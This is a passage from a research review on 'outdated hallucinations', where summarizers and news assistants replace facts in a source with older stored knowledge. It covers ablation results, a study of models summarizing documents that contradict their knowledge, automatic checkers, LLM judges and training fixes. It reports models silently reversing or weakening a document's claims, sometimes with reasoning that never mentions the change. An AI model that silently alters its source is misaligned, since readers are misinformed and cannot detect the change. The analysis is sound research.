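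| Version of Llama 3 8B | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Eight selected blocks off | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Extra training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Extra training, eight selected blocks off | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Extra training, random blocks off | 67.7% | 7.2% |
| Extra training, attention blocks off | 68.4% | 6.8% |

Switching off the selected blocks without extra training removed about two fifths of the answers the model gave from memory, which is good evidence that these blocks help stored facts reach the answer. But after the extra training, switching them off reduced such answers by only another 0.8 points. The choice of blocks mattered, since switching off random ones gave slightly worse results than switching off none. Switching off ten of the selected blocks instead of eight made the model use the passage much less, so the later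 blocks do more than recall facts.

These results do not fit easily with Jin and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL, in which removing late feed-forward blocks had little or no effect. Jin and colleagues removed blocks in groups of five neighboring layers and only at particular words, while Huang and colleagues switched off eight throughout the model. The two studies also used different questions and models. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks may well both be involved. Jeripity Venkata cites *ReDeEP*, which found that some attention heads failed to retain what they had taken from the context and some feed-forward blocks added too much stored knowledge. In the formula, the first fault reduces the shift from the source, and the second increases the old fact's lead.

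## Do current language models and news assistants still do this?

In 2025, news assistants were still naming former office-holders as current ones. In tests from 2026, language models also changed what a document said when it contradicted their stored knowledge, sometimes without any sign of the change. No published test seems to measure how often a 2025 or 2026 model writes outdated facts when it summarizes articles newer than its training text, so the evidence on current models is indirect.

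### TempoSum is too old for current models

TempoSum's newest articles are from 2022. A 2025 model has probably trained on thousands of reports about President Biden, so a 2021 article that gives him that title no longer contradicts what the model learned. The model may even have trained on the article itself. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, think many language models have likely trained on XSum and CNN/DailyMail.

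A new test would need articles published after each model's training cutoff, about facts that had changed since then. The cutoff can be hard to determine. According to *LLMLagBench*, a model may state a cutoff that is too early and also invent events from long after its training ended. Researchers could avoid most of the problem by using only articles published well after the latest plausible cutoff.

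*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested several small open models on a different task, telling real news from falsified news. All of them did worse on events after their cutoff, and the Llama models lost about 5 points of accuracy on average. A model can fail this test because it has never encountered the event. But a summarizer has the article in its prompt, so it can get the new fact right without having learned it.

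### Documents that contradict stored knowledge

The closest experiment on recent models is in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* by Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), who wrote 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair share a template that presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions. One document's claim agrees with what a model should have learned, such as "The Earth orbits around the Sun", and the other's contradicts it, such as "The Sun orbits around the Earth". The documents average 264 words and state the claim in three places, so a model is unlikely to miss it.

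The researchers asked 22 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from eight model families to summarize each document in one sentence. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a separate note that the claim might be wrong. It counted as unfaithful if it weakened the claim, called it false, added a correction, treated the document as fiction or satire, or reversed the claim. Refusals also counted as unfaithful. Another language model labeled the summaries using these rules, and its labels matched the majority label from five human annotators on all 100 summaries in a sample.

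The main measure compares the two versions of each document:

gap = faithful share when the claim agrees − faithful share when the claim contradicts

All 22 checkpoints summarized the agreeing documents faithfully more often than the contradicting ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. An early version of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the smallest gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had the largest. It summarized 99.0% of the agreeing documents faithfully, but only 66.7% of the contradicting ones.

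These totals are a poor guide to outdated facts, because 386 of the pairs concern dangerous or prejudiced claims (for example, that COVID-19 vaccines permanently alter human DNA), which developers train models not to spread. Another 306 pairs concern contested questions, such as whether immigration lowers wages, and the average gap on those was close to zero. Most of the rest are mathematical.

### Results for false facts

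The 52 pairs that Zahraei and colleagues call factual counterfactuals come closest to superseded facts. They contain plainly false but harmless statements, like the one about the Sun. The table shows how often ten finished models summarized the false version faithfully. The last column gives the results when the prompt also instructed the model to report only what the document states and add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of its own.

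| Model | Ordinary request | With instruction to be faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2% | 82.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 67.3% | 65.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 55.8% | 84.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 86.5% | 90.4% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 57.7% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.8% | 86.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.5% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.8% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 73.1% |

These figures are rough because each is based on only 52 documents. Claude's 73.1%, for example, is 38 of 52, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 83%. Zahraei and colleagues do not publish the gap for this category alone. But across the whole study, every model summarized more than 94% of the agreeing documents faithfully, so the contradiction probably caused most of the failures in the table.

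Few of these failures would look like outdated hallucinations to a reader. "Vice President Joe Biden" replaced the article's fact with another and gave no hint of the change, and in this study only silent reversals do the same. Zahraei and colleagues report the types of failure for a group of 248 documents that combines the false facts with false mathematics. When the prompt contained only the request to summarize, Claude added a visible correction to 25.4% of these summaries and silently reversed the claim in 4.4%. GPT-4o silently reversed it in 7.7% and DeepSeek-V3 in 8.5%. These silent reversal rates are much lower than the overall failure rates, but still high for an error that readers cannot see.

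### Model size and reasoning

Larger models were usually less faithful. In the Llama 3.1 family, the overall gap rose from 7.2 points with 8 billion weights to 26.1 points with 70 billion. On the false facts alone, the smaller version of OLMo 3, an open family from the Allen Institute, was 86.5% faithful and the larger version 57.7%. Google's Gemma 3 was an exception, but its larger version did better by only five documents.

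Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models have firmer stored knowledge, detect contradictions more reliably and have been trained more strongly not to repeat false claims. The first reason would also apply to outdated facts, and it fits the question-answering experiments, in which larger models relied more on memory.

Asking a model to reason step by step before writing the summary often made the results worse. The overall gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B and from 15.8 to 24.7 for DeepSeek-V3. It barely changed for GPT-4o and fell from 31.4 to 26.5 for Tulu 3 70B.

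Claude's gap also stayed about the same, but only because Claude became much less faithful on both kinds of document. It summarized 10.3% of the contradicting documents faithfully and 42.4% of the agreeing ones. It often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment, even when the claim was correct. In 86% of its written reasoning on the false facts, Claude argued that the document was untrustworthy. A user who read this reasoning would at least see that Claude objected to the claim. In about a third of its reasoning on the same documents, GPT-4o never mentioned that it was changing anything.

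The artificial documents may explain part of this effect. Zahraei and colleagues also had seven models summarize 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average share of unfaithful summaries from 40.9% to 30.5%. Silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in only two of 4,592 summaries. When the models changed a claim, they mostly weakened it. The researchers think this is because the posts asserted their claims less forcefully than the invented studies. A news article that mentions a new chancellor is written differently from both the posts and the studies, so the error rates for these texts are not good estimates for news.

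### Which stage of training matters

Current language models go through more stages of training than PEGASUS did. After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on example answers. Many then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. For four models, Zahraei and colleagues could test the checkpoint from each stage. The table shows the overall gap in percentage points.

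| Model | After example answers | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models, and the last training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, did little to reduce it. Results on the false facts alone were less consistent. Tulu 3 8B's faithfulness fell from 94.2% after the first stage to 67.3% after the last, while OLMo 3 7B's rose from 84.6% to 86.5%.

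Safety training does not seem to cause the errors on factual claims. Zahraei and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with the usual safety examples and one without. Leaving them out reduced the gap after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points on the dangerous and prejudiced claims, but increased it from 20.8 to 25.0 on the false facts and mathematics. They conclude that models override factual claims mainly because of their stored knowledge, which is also the usual explanation for outdated hallucinations.

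The preference data may still contribute. Developers often train a reward model to score answers the way the preference data would rank them. The researchers gave Tulu 3's reward model pairs of answers, one faithful to the document and one not. It scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs for the contested questions, but in only 23.1% for the false facts. A summarizer trained on such scores would learn to correct factual errors in its source. If the reward model's knowledge were out of date, it might also favor summaries that replace a new fact with the old one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

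### Instructions and retraining

Telling a model to stick to the document usually helps, as the table of false facts shows. Llama 3.1 70B improved the most, from 23 to 43 faithful summaries out of 52, and GPT-4o reached the highest total, 50. Claude did not improve, and Tulu 3 8B got slightly worse.

Across all 940 contradicting documents, the instruction made four of fifteen models less faithful. Gemma 3 12B lost 6.6 points because it had often reported an offensive claim accurately and then added a separate note of disagreement. The instruction forbade such notes, but the model did not switch to plain, faithful summaries. Even GPT-4o sometimes ignored the instruction. When a document claimed that any dose of nuclear radiation causes immediate death, GPT-4o's summary reported evidence "refuting" the claim.

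A similar instruction worked better in Jeripity Venkata's question-answering tests, where one direct sentence gave the answer.

Zahraei and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by retraining. They started from the pre-DPO checkpoint of Tulu 3 8B and reran DPO with 1,119 new pairs, in which the preferred answer faithfully summarized a document that contradicted what the model would otherwise say. The overall gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

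This remedy seems to have barely helped with factual claims. The published percentages imply that faithful summaries of contradicting documents rose from 697 to 815 out of 940. Of the 118 additional summaries, 115 were about dangerous or prejudiced claims. In the group with false facts and false mathematics, the count rose only from 203 to 205 out of 248. The researchers did not measure whether the retraining harmed the model's safety or other abilities.

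Changing a model's internal activity as it reads can also make it more faithful. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers found that this activity differed consistently between agreeing and contradicting documents. Pushing it in one direction along this difference raised the faithful share from 76% to 93% on 100 documents. However, they derived the direction entirely from safety-related pairs, and the benefit collapsed when they roughly doubled the strength that worked best.

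### False claims and updated facts

A model cannot always distinguish a false claim from a new fact. One of the false statements in the study is that someone has conclusively proven that P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. If someone did prove it, a news report of the proof would contradict the model's stored knowledge in the same way. A summary that "corrected" either document would be unfaithful to it, though correcting the false statement would leave the reader better informed. Only the change to the true report would misinform the reader and count as an outdated hallucination.

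Plausibility could also affect how often a model overrides its source. A model that learned Olaf Scholz was chancellor of Germany might have to summarize an article about Chancellor Friedrich Merz. That article is plausible, because countries often change leaders, whereas a passage claiming that the Sun orbits the Earth conflicts with nearly everything else the model has learned about astronomy. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did much worse when a passage was implausible, which suggests that models should accept that Merz is chancellor more easily than that the Sun orbits the Earth.

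By contrast, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments with facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that depend on a person's viewpoint. Altered passages in the prompt were better at changing a model's answer about facts that never change than about facts that change regularly, although the latter are the most likely to need updating. The paper links regularly changing facts to conflicts within the model's memory, since the training text contains several versions of them.

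The documents also present the claim more prominently than a news article might. Zahraei and colleagues made it the main finding and stated it three times. An article about a budget vote may give Merz's title once, in passing, so the new fact has less support in the source. The results for false facts show that recent models can still override a clear source, but the rates could be higher or lower for news about changed facts.

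Tests based on real changes would avoid these problems, and a few now exist for question answering. *ViAdminShift* (2026) uses Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, a single event that changed many local facts. Its passages were all true when written, whereas many earlier tests of knowledge conflict used invented or altered text. The benchmark tests whether a model that can describe the reform can also identify what changed in each ward. Researchers could use the same approach to collect articles for a new version of TempoSum.

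### Summaries of ordinary documents

Most documents do not contradict a model so directly. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries of ordinary material with summaries by five recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5). Human judges rated the human summaries as more faithful but often found the models' summaries more coherent.

The researchers also used four automatic methods that split a summary into separate claims and look for evidence for each. In one version, the source was the only evidence. The table gives the average score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that the source supports more of the summary.

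| Material | Human summaries | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| News, several articles at a time | 0.816 | 0.737–0.763 |
| Chinese novels | 0.843 | 0.771–0.789 |
| Scientific talks | 0.798 | 0.721–0.748 |
| EU legal texts | 0.850 | 0.779–0.803 |
| Research papers, for a general audience | 0.689 | 0.724–0.752 |

The models beat the human writers only on summaries of research papers written for a general audience. People who write these summaries often explain a finding with background that isn't in the paper, and a test that compares the summary only with the paper penalizes that background even when it is correct. For news, the models added more unsupported material than people did, although the prompt included an instruction not to add any.

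The news scores suggest only that recent models still add things to news summaries, which is one of the conditions for an outdated hallucination. They do not establish that a quarter of the models' claims were hallucinations, because the same reading would make 18% of the claims in the human summaries hallucinations too, and the automatic methods also make errors. The scores also do not separate outdated facts from other unsupported material.

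Liu and colleagues also asked the five models to write an abstract for the team's own unpublished paper, which no model could have seen in training. They found eight errors in the five abstracts. Claude's abstract gave the measure of agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, although the paper used Krippendorff's alpha. Gemini's called the checking method "FactCheck" instead of "FaStFact". In both cases a more familiar term replaced a less familiar one, as one would expect if stored knowledge had influenced the wording. Other errors look like ordinary slips, such as counting eight linguistic measures instead of seven. None of the eight errors involved outdated information, but a paper about new experiments gives a model few opportunities to make that mistake.

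### News assistants

The best evidence that the public encounters outdated facts comes from broadcasters' tests of AI assistants. The BBC published the first of these tests in February 2025. In one of its examples, ChatGPT and Copilot answered as if Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon were still in office. Sunak was prime minister until July 2024, and Sturgeon was Scotland's first minister until March 2023.

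The second round was the October 2025 EBU and BBC study, the source of several earlier examples. It covered 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found significant accuracy problems in 20% of them. Outdated information was among the most common of these problems. The results were somewhat better than in the BBC's first round, but the error rate was still high.

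The clearest cases involve offices that had recently changed hands. The answers date from the late spring of 2025.

| Office | Assistant's answer | Correct answer | In office since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | Francis | Leo XIV | May 2025 |
| Chancellor of Germany | Olaf Scholz | Friedrich Merz | May 2025 |
| Secretary general of NATO | Jens Stoltenberg | Mark Rutte | October 2024 |

In one answer from the EBU and BBC study, Copilot contradicted itself by naming Francis as the current pope and also giving the date of his death.

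These are the same kinds of facts that PEGASUS got wrong, but the assistants were answering questions and often had to find their own sources. The study does not give a separate rate for outdated facts. They make up an unknown share of the 20%, and other outdated facts may be counted as sourcing problems, which affected 31% of the answers.

### Memory, an old page or a misread page

An assistant can name Scholz as chancellor for at least three reasons. It may answer from memory, rely on a page from before Merz took office, or misread a current page. Most researchers have only the first in mind when they explain outdated hallucinations.

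Memory is a likely cause when the assistant had a correct page that did not mention the old fact. This can happen even if the model's training ended after the change. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied cases where a model gave an outdated answer to a question about the present, although the researchers had confirmed that it could also give the newer one. Adding a date to the start of the prompt produced the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases, depending on the model. An assistant could therefore have named Stoltenberg in 2025 even if its training text covered Rutte's appointment.

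If an assistant's outdated answer agrees with its source, an old page probably caused the error, as in Copilot's answers about NATO's members and the bird flu vaccine. Old pages can also cause errors when the assistant has found a current one. *ViAdminShift* cites research in which outdated documents distracted models from up-to-date information in the same collection.

A misread page is harder to identify, because current pages often mention the past. An article about Leo XIV's election will probably name Francis several times, and an assistant could take his name from there rather than from its training data. A misread page could also explain Copilot's answer about the pope. A biography of Francis would give the date of his death while calling him "Pope Francis" throughout, and Copilot may have failed to infer that he was no longer pope. It is equally possible that Copilot identified Francis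 as pope from its training data and took only the date from a page.

The published answers and links are rarely enough to decide between these explanations, since an assistant may not cite every page it used. A researcher with access to the system could rerun the same question with only one source, a current page that never mentions Francis. If the assistant still named him, the name would have to come from memory. If it answered correctly, the original error probably came from the pages it had found.

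The assistants have also changed since these tests. The 20% figure describes the assistants of spring 2025, and the rate for current ones could be quite different. In October 2025, the EBU (2025) said that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but no 2026 round seems to have appeared. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results.

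## Can automatic checks catch outdated facts?

Automatic checks can catch some outdated facts, but no published test seems to measure how many. The two checkers that Cheang and colleagues ran on TempoSum agreed only weakly with human annotators, on both older and future articles. Newer checkers use a language model to judge the summary, and that model's knowledge may also be outdated.

### FactCC

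Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced FactCC in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. FactCC is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small pre-trained Transformer. It takes a whole article and one summary sentence and classifies the sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the article.

Kryściński and colleagues had no large collection of human-labeled summaries, so they made about a million training examples from CNN/DailyMail articles. For correct examples, they used sentences from an article, some of them translated into another language and back. For incorrect examples, they replaced a name or number with another from the same article, swapped a pronoun, or added or removed a "not". The model they trained on these examples, FactCC, reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 real summary sentences, compared with 50% for guessing.

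The sentence "Vice President Joe Biden has signed executive orders to speed up vaccine distribution" is a hard case for this method. It has the right person and action, and none of the training changes targeted job titles. A name swap can accidentally produce a wrong title, as when it turns "President Barack Obama" into "President Joe Biden" in a 2014 article, so FactCC may have learned a little about titles. But its training articles end in 2015, and in most of them "Vice President Joe Biden" is correct. FactCC could therefore accept the sentence for the same reason PEGASUS wrote it.

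### QAFactEval

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, check a summary by asking questions about it:

1. A program picks out the noun phrases in the summary.
2. A model writes a question for each phrase, so that the phrase is the answer.
3. Another model tries to answer each question from the summary, and the program drops the questions it can't answer.
4. The same model answers the remaining questions from the article, or marks them as unanswerable.
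5. A trained scorer compares each answer with the original phrase. Unanswerable questions score 0.
6. The average is the summary's score.

The next table shows how this might work for the Biden sentence. The questions and answers are hypothetical.

| Phrase in the summary | Question | Answer from the article |
|---|---|---|
| "Vice President Joe Biden" | Who has signed executive orders to speed up vaccine distribution? | "Biden" |
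| "executive orders" | What has Vice President Joe Biden signed to speed up vaccine distribution? | "a slew of executive orders" |
| "vaccine distribution" | What has Vice President Joe Biden signed executive orders to speed up? | "the distribution of vaccines and tests" |

None of the questions is about Biden's office, so the error can only show up when the scorer compares "Biden" with "Vice President Joe Biden". The scorer may accept these as the same person. In one of Fabbri and colleagues' examples, "Townsend's call-up" scored a full 1.00 against "Andros Townsend's call-up". Even if the first answer scored 0, perfect scores for the other two would give an average of 0.67. In a summary with ten noun phrases, one failed match would lower the average by only 0.1.

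The false title also appears in the other two questions, which could help expose the error. If the answering model marks both as unanswerable because no vice president signed anything in the article, the summary will get a very low score. Whether it does so depends on how strictly it treats a false detail in a question.

### Agreement with human annotators

Cheang and colleagues compared both checkers with human judgments using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a checker and the annotators put the summaries in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

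| Articles | Checker | Older articles | Future articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | FactCC | −0.03 | 0.138 |
| BBC | QAFactEval | 0.406 | 0.317 |
| CNN | FactCC | 0.219 | 0.235 |
| CNN | QAFactEval | 0.303 | 0.377 |

Cheang and colleagues correctly conclude that both checkers are weak on future data, but the checkers were about as weak on older data. Three of the four correlations are higher for the future articles. The paper does not give the number of summaries behind each figure. If each figure covers all four models' summaries of the articles on which the annotators agreed (between 412 and 508 per test set), only FactCC's improvement on the BBC articles is too large to be easily explained by chance.

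Fabbri and colleagues had found similar weaknesses on older summaries. FactCC's balanced accuracy was 57% and QAFactEval's was 63% on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated. Both did better on CNN/DailyMail summaries that FactCC's developers had labeled, where FactCC scored 77% and QAFactEval scored 84%.

The correlations may make the checkers look slightly worse than they are. If the human judgment was only "faithful" or "unfaithful", many summaries were tied, and even a perfect checker could not reach a correlation of 1. If a share p of the summaries is unfaithful, the maximum is about √(3p(1 − p)), which is 0.87 when half are unfaithful and 0.75 when a quarter are. QAFactEval's correlation is well below both limits.

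FactCC also ranks the models wrongly on BBC articles. The table compares the checkers' average scores (higher is better) with the share of summaries in which annotators found non-verifiable hallucinations.

| Model and BBC articles | FactCC | QAFactEval | Non-verifiable (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, older | 14.44 | 27.99 | 21.36% |
| Transformer, older | 17.97 | 3.99 | 82.52% |
| PEGASUS, future | 11.24 | 24.97 | 24.07% |
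| Transformer, future | 15.45 | 2.28 | 67.59% |

FactCC ranks the Transformer first in both periods, although most of the Transformer's summaries were nonsensical or contained made-up information. QAFactEval ranks the models correctly, but its scores can't be used to count outdated facts. On the future articles, it gives the Transformer less than a tenth of PEGASUS's score, even though the Transformer produced slightly fewer outdated summaries.

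### Language models as judges

Many researchers now give a language model an article and its summary and ask whether the article supports the summary. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) report in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* that models used this way miss many errors and are often misled by fluent writing. But the models could often explain an error they had missed once they were told that the summary was unfaithful. Koupaee and colleagues therefore had half of a group of models argue that the summary was faithful and the other half argue that it was unfaithful, which caught more errors.

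FaithJudge, from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), instead shows the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. This should work well for outdated titles, since several models may make the same mistake. But someone must first label summaries of that article, which is impractical for today's news.

A wrong job title also changes very little of a sentence. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured whether judges ignore edits that should not affect their verdict and respond to small edits that should. Judges that were stable under the first kind of edit (average score 0.945) scored only 0.319 on the second. The test was not specific to summaries, but changing "President" to "Vice President" is an edit of the second kind.

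**Judges with outdated knowledge.** The closest experiment is in question answering. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. It then replaced the reference with an answer that contradicted the model's stored knowledge. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four judges lost on FreshQA, a question set that includes questions about changing facts.

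| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

A new office-holder is more like a plausible replacement, so the second column is the better guide. The judges also lost less accuracy on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones. The loss nearly disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge had already learned, which suggests that stored knowledge caused the errors.

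Prompting helped only partly. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on random replacements from 32.8 to 21.5 points. Step-by-step reasoning increased that loss to 35.0 but reduced the loss on plausible replacements from 8.4 to 2.1.

The most common failure was rejecting a candidate that matched the new reference. For summaries, this would mean flagging "President Joe Biden" as an error because the judge's outdated knowledge lists Biden as vice president. The opposite mistake, accepting "Vice President" despite the article, seems to have been less common. Lee and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to summarization.

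Sun and colleagues found a smaller effect with GPT-4o as the judge. On 50 examples, its agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. In one case, it rejected an answer that accurately repeated a passage's absurd advice on toothache. Because GPT-5.2 had trouble answering questions when a passage contradicted its knowledge, Sun and colleagues suspect that newer models could be worse judges. Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 as a judge suggest the opposite.

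A judge model may be more likely to accept an outdated fact when nothing in its prompt plainly contradicts it. *LLMLagBench* warns that an evaluator could give a high score to the answer that the boxer George Foreman was still alive in 2025, although he died that March. A newer judge model helps with older articles, but its training text still won't cover later events, such as a change of government.

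### Checking against the source or the web

A checker can compare a summary with the source alone or with outside evidence as well. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that extracts up to ten claims from a news summary and looks for evidence in the source, on Wikipedia and on the open web. Two language models then check whether the evidence contradicts each claim, and a third rewrites the claims that fail.

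The choice of evidence determines which of TempoSum's labels a checker would flag, assuming it makes no mistakes.

| Human label | Source only | Facts on the publication date | Web pages from any date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Flags | Accepts | May flag if the fact has since changed |
| Outdated | Flags | Flags | May accept if an old page supports it |
| Non-verifiable | Flags | Flags false or unsupported claims | Flags false or unsupported claims |

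A check that compares a summary only with its source article should catch every outdated fact, but it also flags correct additions, such as "US" before "President Joe Biden", and does not show which flagged claims are wrong. A check against outside facts accepts correct additions but may miss ungrammatical text. It also flags mistakes that the summary copied accurately from the article.

Web evidence needs a date limit. Someone who checks the 2021 summary today will find thousands of old pages that support "Vice President Joe Biden" and newer pages that show Biden is no longer president. Liu and colleagues reserve the term "genuine hallucination" for claims that no credible source can verify. Taken literally, this definition would exclude the outdated title.

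Even together, the first two checks cannot separate outdated claims from non-verifiable ones. For that, a checker also has to look up earlier facts.

### Comparing office-holders with dated records

A simple program could catch politicians' outdated titles with a database such as Wikidata, which TempoSum already uses to find changed offices. It would extract each claim that a person holds an office, look up when the person's term began and ended, and compare those dates with the article's publication date. The title is current if the term had begun but not ended by that date, and outdated if it had ended.

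| Claim | Term | Article | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice President Joe Biden | January 2009 – January 2017 | 2021 | Outdated |
| President Joe Biden | January 2021 – January 2025 | 2021 | Current |
| Prime Minister David Cameron | May 2010 – July 2016 | 2020 | Outdated |
| Prime Minister Boris Johnson | July 2019 – September 2022 | 2020 | Current |

Comparing dates is easy, but extracting the claims is harder. The program must distinguish "former vice president" from "vice president". It must also accept a 2020 summary that says Prime Minister David Cameron called a referendum in 2016, because he held that title at the time. Kryściński and colleagues describe an earlier checker that compared facts extracted from a summary with facts extracted from its source. It had trouble with negation and with different words for the same relation, so a similar check for outdated facts could fail to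 match "premier" with "prime minister".

Gaps in the database are a more serious risk, especially if a language model makes the final decision. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet technical standards instead of politicians. Four LLM judges decided whether an answer cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. With a correct record of replacements, each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup would have caught all 48.

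The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 the judges caught. The judges could always see the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards.

| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
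| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Warning the judges that the record might omit replacements helped three of them recover most of the detections they had lost, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that were still in force, compared with none before the warning.

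A database of politicians is most likely to be incomplete just after someone new takes office, which is also when summarizers are likely to be out of date. Friedrich Merz replaced Olaf Scholz as German chancellor in May 2025, but until someone entered the change in the database, the program would label "Chancellor Olaf Scholz" as current. The program should therefore treat a missing end date as uncertain when the article names someone else as the officeholder, and keep this result separate from that of the check against the source article.

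A web search could settle the uncertain cases if the program asks about each office directly. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight models with web search on recent deaths and departures from office. One direct question was whether Anne Hidalgo, who left office in March 2026, was still mayor of Paris. An indirect request was for city leaders who could sign a pledge, with no mention of her. With the models' own search tools and high reasoning effort, median accuracy on departures from office was 15 points lower for indirect requests. In a separate setup with a shared search tool, about half of the failures on departures were cases where the model never searched to check whether the person was still in office. A program that extracts the claims from a summary can ask about every one, instead of making a general request to check the summary and leaving the model to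 decide which titles to look up.

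## What reduces outdated hallucinations?

A training method called CLIFF reduced outdated hallucinations in summaries of BBC articles but not of CNN articles. A second method, ENT, helped with neither. These seem to be the only methods tested by counting outdated facts in news summaries. Newer methods improve automatic faithfulness scores, but their developers did not check for outdated facts.

### CLIFF and ENT

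Cheang and colleagues applied both methods to PEGASUS and annotated the summaries as before. The table gives the results on the future articles, with counts inferred from the published percentages.

| Articles and error | PEGASUS | With CLIFF | With ENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, outdated | 39.81% (43 of 108) | 25.00% (27) | 44.44% (48) |
| BBC, any hallucination | 61.11% (66 of 108) | 41.67% (45) | 61.11% (66) |
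| CNN, outdated | 3.94% (5 of 127) | 6.30% (8) | 3.94% (5) |
| CNN, any hallucination | 10.24% (13 of 127) | 18.11% (23) | 40.94% (52) |

Shuyang Cao and Lu Wang developed CLIFF in 2021. It creates bad examples by corrupting reference summaries, for instance by swapping one name for another, or by blanking out a phrase and having a model fill it in. It then uses contrastive learning to train the summarizer to represent faithful and unfaithful summaries differently. Since some of the bad examples contain wrong names, this could plausibly make the summarizer less likely to name outdated office-holders.

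On the BBC articles, CLIFF removed 16 of the 43 outdated summaries. A drop this large would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.02 if the two sets of summaries were independent samples), although the true reduction could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points. For the 2020 article on which PEGASUS wrote "Prime Minister David Cameron", CLIFF correctly wrote "Prime Minister Boris Johnson" and left out the death toll that PEGASUS had misreported.

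Cheang and colleagues conclude that CLIFF discourages the model from relying on stored knowledge. Their results are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that CLIFF made the model less likely to hallucinate in general. Outdated summaries fell by 37%, but hallucinated summaries of all kinds also fell, by 32%.

On the CNN articles, CLIFF increased the number of outdated summaries by three, which could easily be chance. The increase in hallucinations of all kinds, from 13 to 23, is harder to dismiss as chance but still not conclusive (p ≈ 0.07). PEGASUS made so few outdated errors on these articles that even a good method would have had little to improve.

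ENT uses a program to find the named entities in the article, such as people and places, and a copying mechanism to encourage the summarizer to reuse them. Cheang and colleagues suspect that ENT failed because such programs recognize "Boris Johnson" but not "the prime minister", so the mechanism doesn't apply to titles.

ENT would not prevent either of the errors that Cheang and colleagues illustrate. In the 2021 article, ENT could copy "Joe Biden", but the model could still put "Vice President" before the name. In the 2020 article, ENT could copy "Boris Johnson" but could not link him to "the prime minister" in another sentence. A mechanism that also copied titles would fix the first error but not the second, because avoiding the second requires the model to work out who holds the office.

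This does not explain why ENT quadrupled the hallucinations on CNN articles. Of those 52 summaries, 47 contained no outdated fact, so ENT evidently caused some other problem there.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a method that needs no extra training. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for every word of the summary, once with the source and once without. The second run gets only the instruction and the summary so far. Each run gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the method combines the two:

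score = (1 + a) × logit with source − a × logit without source

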